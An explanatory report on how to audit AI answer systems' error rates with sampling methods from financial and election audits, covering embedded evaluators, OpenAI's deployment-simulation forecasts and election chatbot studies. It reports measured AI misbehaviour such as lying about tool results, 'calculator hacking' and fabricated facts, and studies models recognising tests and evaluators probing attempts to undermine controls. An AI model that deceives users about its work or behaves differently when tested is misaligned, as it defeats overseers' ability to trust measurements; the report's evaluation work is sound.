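A test of 59 answers takes little work, but it fails many good products. The table shows how often a product would pass each of five tests of the 5% claim. Each test has a just under 5% risk of wrongly accepting the claim.

| Answers checked | Errors allowed | Passes if true rate is 7.3% | Passes if 2% | Passes if 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.1% | 30% | 55% |
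| 93 | 1 | 0.7% | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 0.5% | 55% | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 0.2% | 70% | 96% |
| 311 | 9 | under 0.1% | 90% | over 99% |

The auditor chooses a row based on the expected error rate. If Marlow's true rate were 2%, comfortably within its claim, it would still fail the smallest test 70% of the time. If an earlier audit found a rate near 7.3%, there is little point in looking for evidence that the rate is below 5%. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British regulator's edition of the international standard, notes that auditors normally skip a test of controls when they expect too many failures.

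Both standards treat wrongly accepting as a more serious mistake than wrongly rejecting. An auditor who wrongly rejects a company's accounts usually does more work and finds the mistake before giving an opinion. But an outsider who publishes "Marlow fails its accuracy test" may do no further work, and the headline could harm an honest provider. The larger samples in the table are therefore justified for a public test.

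An auditor has to choose the test in advance or use one that allows for repeated looks at the results. If an auditor finds one error among 59 answers, then checks 34 more and applies the 93-answer rule, a bad product gets two chances to pass. At a true error rate of 5%, this raises its overall chance of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%.

Financial auditors can also accept more risk in a sample because they have other evidence. The PCAOB describes a model in which

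allowable sampling risk = overall risk / (inherent risk × control risk × risk that other checks fail)

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious misstatement arises, and control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it. If the overall risk is 5%, inherent risk is 100%, control risk is 50%, and the auditor's other checks have a 30% chance of failing, the sample can have a 33% risk of missing the misstatement. In a test with a 5% limit and no errors allowed, that would reduce the sample from 59 items to 22. An outside auditor of Marlow usually has only the sample and so cannot use this reduction.

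### Monetary-unit sampling

In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor treats every crown in the accounts as a separate item, draws crowns at random and examines the invoices that contain them. An invoice's chance of selection is therefore proportional to its value, which gives larger invoices the greater attention they deserve.

For an answer system, the equivalent of an invoice's value is the number of people who ask a question multiplied by a score for its stakes. The scores below range from 1 for everyday facts to 10 for health.

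| Question | Times asked | Stakes | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose of a painkiller for a child | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Capital of Australia | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 29,000 |
| Tonight's election result | 5,000 | 3 | 15,000 | 44,000 |
| A film's release date | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 45,000 |

To pick three questions, the auditor takes a random starting point between 1 and 15,000 and then every 15,000th point after it. A start of 6,000 gives points 6,000, 21,000 and 36,000, which fall in the first three questions. Any question with at least 15,000 points is certain to be selected. For each selected question, the auditor then draws one of the answers users received.

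The unweighted share of wrong answers in such a sample estimates the harm-weighted error rate. With the same stakes, a sample of 1,000 Marlow answers would contain about 667 on health, law and money, 233 on everyday facts and 100 on breaking news, and about 10.1% would be wrong. Every answer has equal weight in the provider's claim, so the auditor must undo the sample's weighting, as with any unequal-probability sample, before comparing the result with 5%.

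Monetary-unit sampling is good at finding overstated invoices but poor at finding understated ones, because an invoice recorded at too low a value has too small a chance of being selected. Sampling questions by their stakes has the same problem. If the auditor rates a question about mixing cleaning products as low-stakes, the sample will probably miss a dangerous answer to it. Accountants can check an invoice's value against other documents, but a question's stakes are a matter of judgement and can't be checked that way.

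### Risk-limiting election audits

Election officials can use a risk-limiting audit, a method developed by the statistician Philip Stark, to check whether the announced winner really won without always recounting every ballot. They draw paper ballots at random until the evidence for the announced result is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result.

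Suppose the announced winner of a two-candidate race received 55% of the vote, and the risk limit is 5%. Officials start with a score of 1. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 0.55 / 0.50, or 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9. If the race were really a tie, the score would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by the betting argument behind confidence sequences. The officials can therefore stop and confirm the result once the score reaches 20. If the announced shares are right, this takes about 600 ballots on average, compared with about 15,000 for a result of 51% to 49%.

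Marlow's auditor can test the 5% claim in the same way. If the auditor expects a true rate of 2%, each correct answer multiplies the score by 0.98 / 0.95 and each wrong one by 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4. The score reaches 20 after 97 answers if none is wrong, 127 if one is wrong, and 158 if two are. If the true rate is 2%, the test needs about 250 answers on average. The auditor can check the score after every answer and continue for as long as the budget lasts, and the risk of wrongly accepting the claim will still be at most 5%.

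However, an election audit that finds weak evidence ends in a full count, which gives the right result. Nobody can check all 10 million of Marlow's answers, so the auditor has to set a maximum sample size in advance. If the score has not reached 20 by the time the sample reaches that size, the auditor has to report that the claim remains unconfirmed.

### Where the analogies fail

Ballots and ledgers don't change during an audit, so two teams that recount the same box of ballots should get the same totals. Marlow, however, may give two auditors different answers to the same question. A second auditor therefore has to recheck the saved answers, which are the only real counterpart to paper ballots, instead of asking again.

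Auditors can also check ledgers and ballots against known totals. The invoices should add up to the figure in the accounts, and officials know how many ballots each box should hold. An outsider with a collection of donated chats has no such total. An auditor with access to Marlow's log can compare the number of entries with the number of answers the provider says it served that month, but both figures come from the provider.

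The largest difference is that judging whether an answer is correct is harder than reading the mark on a ballot. If annotators wrongly flag 2% of correct answers, a system that never makes a mistake will fail the 59-answer test 70% of the time. The auditor should therefore have an expert review every flagged answer before counting it as an error. Missed errors make the test too lenient. If annotators find only 80% of the wrong answers, a true error rate of 5% looks like 4%, so the auditor needs 74 answers without a flagged error instead of 59.

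Some answers will remain in dispute after review. The auditor can run the test twice, counting the disputed answers first as correct and then as wrong, and give a verdict only if both results are the same.

### Rules on evidence

Financial auditors cannot replace a sampled item just because it is awkward. Under the FRC's standard, if the sample includes a properly voided cheque, the auditor examines another one, because a voided cheque needs no approval. If the company has lost the paperwork for a cheque, the auditor has to count it as a failure. Similarly, an auditor of Marlow can replace a log entry that turns out to be the provider's own automated test, because such tests lie outside the target population, but has to keep a rambling question about tax law.

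Counting lost answers as errors stops a provider from passing the audit by losing its worst answers. The rule makes sense when the provider lost them, but if the auditor's own software failed to save them, it would penalize the provider for the auditor's mistake. The rule also suits testing a claimed error rate better than estimating the actual rate, because it would raise the estimate to its worst-case bound.

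The PCAOB does not require an auditor to pursue items that cannot be examined if the conclusion would be the same with all of them counted as misstatements. Suppose the auditor samples 311 of Marlow's answers, with nine errors allowed, and finds six errors and two answers whose text has been lost. Marlow passes even if both lost answers were wrong. With nine errors and two lost answers, the auditor would have to recover the missing text or fail the product. The PCAOB also asks auditors to consider whether the reason for the losses casts doubt on the company's honesty.

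A provider may describe an error as a one-off. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard, defines an anomaly as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of the population, and the FRC expects auditors to accept such a claim only in extremely rare cases, after further checks. If the auditor accepts it, the error still counts but is not projected to the rest of the population. Suppose one of Marlow's 73 errors came from an hour-long fault that, according to the log, affected exactly 2,000 answers. The auditor would project the other 72 errors to the rest of the month and add the 2,000, which lowers the estimate only from 7.3% to 7.2%. A provider's promise that it has since fixed the fault would not change the June figure.

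Projection also prevents a provider from resolving an audit by correcting only the sampled errors. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects an overstatement of $60,000. Likewise, correcting the 73 errors in Marlow's sample would leave nearly all of the month's 730,000 errors uncorrected. If many errors share a cause, such as one outdated web page, the auditor can search the log for other answers that relied on it.

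Financial auditors must also keep records that an experienced auditor unconnected to the job could follow. For an answer system, those records include the sampling frame, the code that drew the sample, every saved answer, and the sources that annotators used. They should also include each annotator's original verdict and a list of replaced items with the reasons. A second auditor could then redraw the sample, judge some answers again, and recalculate the result.

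### Who draws the sample, and who can recognise it

The auditor should draw the sample, even if the provider holds the log. But a provider that extracts the log could still leave out embarrassing answers, and a random sample of what remains would not reveal this. Financial auditors look for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents and checking whether each shipment appears in the accounts. Similarly, an auditor of Marlow can ask questions from ordinary user accounts during the month and later look for them in the log. If the auditor asks 59 questions and all of them appear, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log omits less than 5% of questions of that kind.

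If an auditor chooses answers from a log after Marlow has given them, the provider cannot improve them for the test. An auditor who asks new questions has to make them look like ordinary use. Hundreds of neat questions from one new account in an hour would be easy to spot, and a model may also detect a test from the wording. Spreading the questions over several ordinary accounts and many days makes them harder to pick out.

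The provider should not see the questions beforehand either. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, in which developers submit models for testing on data hidden from them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes it as voluntary and initially limited to models that process images and text, with tasks in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. Hiding the data prevents developers from training on the test, but they still know that a test is taking place and choose which model to submit, so the results may not match what a product's users receive. NIST warns against assuming that early results predict performance across all real-world uses.

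### Who pays

Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, but law and professional standards limit what those firms may do. Outside evaluation of AI companies has few such protections. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

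Some evaluators refuse payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the nonprofit, which tests advanced AI models, takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce, another nonprofit, was due to start a six-week pilot at OpenAI in early December 2026. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space, but pays neither Transluce nor its staff.

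An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the company it evaluates. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be invited back.

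### Who may block publication

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promises in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish its results. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of confidential information.

A right to redact can remove much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they cannot check much of the reasoning.

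OpenAI's terms, announced in November, are tighter in some respects. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for another evaluator, Apollo Research. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both evaluators may say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

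In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered the pilot much narrower than that, partly because no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

An error-rate audit should need far fewer redactions than these assessments. The counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions reveal little about how a model works, and the auditor can remove users' personal details before publishing examples. A contract can therefore guarantee from the start that the auditor may publish the sample size, the counts, the rule for correctness and the number of lost answers. If the provider could redact those, the audit would offer little more assurance than a laboratory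 figure.

### What current schemes require

None of these arrangements requires anyone to measure an error rate. Those at Anthropic and OpenAI concern other risks. METR's November report is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to undermine the controls on them. NIST's programme measures performance, but only on its own tasks and for developers who volunteer.

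The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an audit of error rates. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year, and ChatGPT's search function now falls under these rules. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how auditors should assess risk, gather evidence and use samples, in terms familiar to financial auditors. But the auditors judge whether a company has met its legal duties, and neither the Act nor the regulation sets a tolerable error rate for answers.

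Those duties include assessing and reducing risks to public health and elections. If a provider hasn't measured how often its answers on those subjects are wrong, an auditor could reasonably ask how it knows that its safeguards work. The provider could respond with an error rate from a random sample of its log, which the auditor could test with the methods above. Under the present rules, it could also offer other evidence.

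## How well laboratory figures match measurements in use

A laboratory figure is an accuracy or error rate that a company publishes about its own system. A field measurement tests the product as users receive it, with questions like the ones they ask. The two can differ without either being wrong, because the company and the outside auditor may have asked different questions, tested different versions or counted errors differently.

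### Three sources of questions

Companies take their test questions from three main sources:

| Source | What the error rate describes |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks, such as SimpleQA | A fixed list of questions, often chosen because models found them hard |
| Conversations that users flagged | Questions on which an earlier model made a mistake that somebody noticed |
| Samples of real traffic | Ordinary use, apart from any traffic that the company left out |

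The source of the questions can affect a measured error rate more than the choice of model does. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the company's own tests of gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies. Without web access, it answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. With web access, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, 4.8% of its answers contained a major factual error. Besides allowing web access and ignoring minor errors, the second test probably had easier questions.

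### GPT-5 on real traffic

The traffic test compared four models, all more than a year old now. It remains a useful example because OpenAI published both a claim-level and an answer-level rate:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

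Only the claim-level rate includes minor errors. Under Marlow's any-error rule, gpt-5-thinking's error rate would probably be well above 4.8%. Its answers averaged about 7.5 claims each, including roughly 0.34 wrong claims. If no answer had more than one wrong claim, about 34% of the answers would contain an error. The share would be lower if some answers had several wrong claims, but how much lower cannot be calculated from the published figures.

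An AI model with web access did the grading. To check it, people judged some of the claims it had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

This check is hard to interpret because disagreements were far more common than the errors the test was counting. In each disagreement, either the grader or a person flagged the claim and the other did not. If the grader flagged 4.5% of the claims and people disagreed with it on about 25%, people must have flagged at least 20.5%, over four times as many as the grader, which fits poorly with OpenAI's account. The checked claims were therefore probably not a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's claims, and the 75% cannot be converted into the detection and false-alarm rates that a correction needs. Inspecting only the disagreements also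 misses any error that both the grader and the people overlooked.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) test the models on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. They measure how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

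The Astra card warns that its rates for conversations flagged by users "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production". OpenAI expects them to be much higher than the true rates because these conversations are especially prone to errors. But users can report only the mistakes they notice. Someone who believes a wrong drug dose will not flag it, so the set may contain few of the most convincing errors.

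Testing on flagged conversations can also exaggerate progress. Suppose Marlow's old and new models are each wrong on 7.3% of users' questions, but tend to get different questions wrong. The auditor collects questions that the old model got wrong and asks both models again. The old model fails on 65% of them and the new one on 40%. The new model appears to make 38% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate in ordinary use. The comparisons in OpenAI's cards would have this bias if many of the flagged conversations came from the older model.

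### Astra's changing hallucination rate

On the afternoon of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's launch post listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The figure was 2% by 5:20 p.m. and 4.2% again by the following evening. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the page.

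Both rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 percentage points. This suggests a change in something the two tests shared, such as the questions or the grader, though chance could have contributed. The revision also made Astra's advantage look larger, because its rate went from about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's to about a fifth.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Noise of that size hardly matters for a score of 60%, but it is as large as Astra's hallucination rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card gives barely any details of the internal hallucination test and omits the number of test items. The number matters because, if the two runs were independent, a fall from 4.2% to 2% could be chance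 with 300 items but not with 3,000.

The launch post also states that its scores are the highest achieved at any effort level, where effort is the amount of reasoning a model does before it replies. A user whose product runs at a lower level may get more wrong answers.

Companies often have good reasons to correct a figure. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test, and recorded the change in the card's dated log. Readers of the launch post, however, could discover that the hallucination rate had changed only from archived copies. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that last-minute changes are not unusual but companies should report what changed in the test.

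### Forecasting from real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that comes closer to ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeping everything that came before each one.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
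3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real replies and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

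Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or unsafe replies about mental health, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a tool. None was plain factual error. The closest, "fabricated facts", applies when a model presents something as true although its private reasoning indicates otherwise. An outdated passport fee does not count if nothing in the model's reasoning indicates that it is wrong.

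OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for the public, says the researchers registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance. But the longer paper reports that the team registered forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes in the figures they used for comparison, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

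### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the usual test predicted the direction of seven (54%).

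There were only 13 predictions, and the researchers made nine of them retrospectively. The simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was right. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were ties, where the test detected no extremist content from either model and so predicted no change.

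Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 replies when the true number was 10. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in eight of 11 categories, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

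The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The registered comparison scored each forecast p by

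score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of cases found in N real replies. A lower score is better, and on average the true rate earns the lowest. Common misbehaviours affect the average score most, so a few categories largely decided the result. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had a better average score than the assumption of no change. The method therefore did most damage to its own record in the category closest to factual accuracy.

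### Where the forecasts went wrong

The largest error was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. To find the causes of such errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of conversation were the same as in real use, so any difference between the simulated and real replies had to come from the artificial setting. They then isolated the effect of changes in what users asked by comparing this simulation with the one that used conversations from the previous model.

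The artificial setting caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched live use perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed the software.

Tools are a more lasting problem because their results depend on when a model uses them. A simulation that repeats last month's question about an election may retrieve today's web pages instead of those available then. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, the researchers used another AI model to imitate the tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model was given the original session, the matching code and records of earlier tool use, that rate rose to 49.5%, about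 what guessing would produce.

OpenAI also does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It could still reveal new problems that are common enough. For example, the researchers' automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

The GPT-5.6 card suggests that the setting has improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. But the company had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. Forecasts are useful as evidence only if the company keeps its measuring method stable long enough to test them.

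### Whether models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might take more care than it does with users, which would make its laboratory figure too favourable. Williams and colleagues looked for such recognition in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and had an AI monitor look for reasoning about grading or oversight.

| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
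|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI's private question-answering test | 98.9% | 0.8% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | 99.99% | 62% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every conventional test as a test, often from its format. The simulated conversations looked much like real ones, as expected, since users had written the prompts. Some of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests were school assignments or users' own attempts to test it.

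A model may recognize a test without changing its answers. On the mathematics and question-answering tests, the model seldom reasoned about grading, and the monitor rated the effect on its decisions below 1 on a scale from 0 to 100. On tests that tempted models to cheat, the average rating was about 73. Test awareness is therefore probably a smaller problem for factual benchmarks than for tests of honesty, although a monitor can judge only the reasoning that a model writes out.

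### One grader on both sides

Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release. This is the right way to test a forecast, because changing graders could create a difference where none existed, but it cannot show whether the rates themselves are accurate.

Suppose a grader flags half of Marlow's wrong answers and 1% of its correct ones. If the true error rate is 7.3%, the grader will flag about 4.6% of answers in use. A perfect simulation scored by the same grader would also produce 4.6%. The forecast would match the measurement, but both would be 2.7 points below the true rate. Simulating more conversations would make the agreement more precise without correcting the shortfall.

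The paper acknowledges this limit, describing its rates as the outputs of fixed procedures that may be imperfect. To check whether the rates are accurate, people would have to judge a random sample of the real replies, including ones that the grader passed.

### Two audits of voting answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, two outside groups measured how often chatbots gave voters wrong information. The more detailed account is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. In June, the institute put 20 questions about each of ten states to six models, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions were ordinary, such as how to vote by mail, and five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims.

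The researchers wrote reference answers from official sources before scoring the ordinary questions. An AI model looked for possible faults, and seven analysts then assigned the scores:

| Result on ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Incomplete or unclear | about 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

Many errors came from recent changes in the law. Five of the six models gave Arizona's old deadline for voters to fix a signature problem, five business days instead of five calendar days. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for the election.

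The wording of the question also affected what the answers included. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identifier, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the identifier, and four of those explained the signature check. A benchmark of short, direct questions would probably miss such omissions.

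When asked leading questions, the models endorsed the false claim in only about 1% of English answers. In most of the other cases where they did not refute it, they gave an ambiguous reply. The 1% is not directly comparable with the 12%, because answers were scored mainly on how they treated the claim, not on every detail. Still, a question designed to mislead a chatbot may be easier for it to answer correctly than an ordinary one about a deadline that changed last year.

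The 12% describes the answers in this test, not those American voters get in general. The researchers chose states partly for their recent changes and disputes, which probably raised the rate. They also gave every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. They reached five of the six models through APIs, with web search on, and asked each question once. The 900 English answers shared 150 questions, which makes the 12% less precise.

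For the other study, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had the consulting firm Dewey Square Group test seven products. McQue reported on it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises McQue's article, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained mistakes that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline or polling day.

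The headline rates are similar, but the studies counted different things:

| | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | IFPG |
|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Systems | Six models, five through APIs | Seven products, partly through an API |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% in English | 13.9% |
| Able to mislead a voter | All of the 12% | 5.9% |
| ChatGPT | 11%, including incomplete answers | About 10%, outdated or inaccurate only |
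| Claude | 36%, including incomplete answers | About 33%, outdated or inaccurate only |

The largest difference is in what counts as misleading. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue judged that every outdated or inaccurate answer could mislead a voter, while IFPG judged that fewer than half of them could.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its website answers and found them comparable. The objection is reasonable in principle, but Wang and colleagues found an average gap of a few points between APIs and websites, and a gap of that size would not explain an error rate of one in three. Election safeguards might have a larger effect than that average suggests, and publishing IFPG's comparison would help settle the question.

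OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". This appears to refer to a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots for a list after they had declined to recommend candidates. It would not be a strong objection to ordinary questions about deadlines.

The products also changed during the campaign. According to a 20 October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now receives voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials. The June audit could not measure the effect of that change. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving, but that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions.

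An AI system can have a low overall error rate but a high error rate on voting questions. Anthropic told NPR that in one week of September, about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude asked who or what to vote for. If questions about how to vote were equally rare and Claude got a third of them wrong, those errors would add only about 0.003 percentage points to its overall error rate. A company that publishes only an overall figure could miss a serious problem for the few people affected.

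### Gaps in both directions

Products in use can do better than laboratory figures suggest, as well as worse. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time. Oumi found that Google's AI Overviews, which used Gemini 3 with web search, were wrong on about 9% of a similar set of questions. Search probably explains much of the difference, although Oumi could assess only some of the overviews.

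Wang and colleagues turned search off where possible and found that the websites were less accurate than the APIs. A product's search tool can therefore improve on the bare model while its other parts make the answers worse. The choice of questions can also raise or lower the error rate.

### Splitting a gap into five parts

An auditor can find how much each test condition contributes to the gap between a laboratory figure and a field measurement by changing one condition at a time. Suppose Marlow's provider publishes an error rate of 7.5% in January. The provider tested the bare model on benchmark questions, scored only the main answer to each question, and used an automated grader. An outside audit in June finds a rate of 7.3%.

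| What changes | Error rate after the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the laboratory figure) | 7.5% | |
| Date: the June version of the model | 6.0% | −1.5 points |
| Product: search, settings and filters as users have them | 2.5% | −3.5 |
| Questions: a random sample of users' questions | 4.0% | +1.5 |
| Scoring rule: any false statement counts | 6.1% | +2.1 |
| Grader: people's verdicts, after adjudication | 7.3% | +1.2 |

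The two published rates differ by only 0.2 points because large differences between laboratory and field conditions happen to cancel out, so the laboratory figure is not a reliable guide to the product. If a later update made the search tool worse, the field rate could rise sharply while the laboratory figure stayed the same.

The size of each part depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the bare model gets 12% of users' questions wrong, because it knows nothing about recent news. With the June version, the original scoring rule and the automated grader, the rates are:

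| | Benchmark questions | Users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Product | 2.5% | 4.0% |

If the auditor changes the product first, the product change accounts for −3.5 points and the question change for +1.5. If the questions change first, they account for +6.0 points and the product for −8.0. The total is −2.0 either way. Averaging the two orders assigns −5.75 points to the product and +3.75 to the questions, but publishing all four rates is better because an average hides that search helps much more with users' questions.

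An auditor cannot simply add up differences from separate studies, because the effect of search in one study may depend on its questions, and the effect of a stricter rule may depend on how long the answers are. OpenAI's breakdown of its forecasting errors avoids this problem by holding some conditions fixed while changing others, but it covers misbehaviour and does not vary the grader.

### A matched study

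To measure the five parts properly, an auditor and a provider could run one study together:

1. The provider hands over the questions, reference answers, scoring rule, grader and settings behind its laboratory figure.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of users' questions from the provider's log, along with any earlier messages in each conversation.
3. Within the same few days, the auditor puts both sets of questions to the bare model and to the product, which gives four groups of answers.
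4. The laboratory's grader scores all the answers under both rules. People do the same for a random subsample of each group, without knowing which system wrote an answer.
5. The auditor runs the benchmark questions on the version of the model that produced the original figure.

The scoring rule and the grader are the easiest parts to study, because the auditor can rescore saved answers. Measuring the effect of the product is also fairly efficient, since the bare model and the product answer the same questions. Suppose each set has 1,000 questions, and on users' questions the product corrects 95 of the bare model's errors and introduces 15 new ones. The product's estimated error rate is then 8.0 points lower than the bare model's, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.0 points.

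The effect of the questions is harder to measure because the two sets have no questions in common. With 1,000 questions in each set, the product's difference of 1.5 points has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the auditor could not rule out chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the auditor would need about 2,200 questions in each set. These calculations assume the grader's verdicts are correct. Using people's verdicts to correct them would widen the margins.

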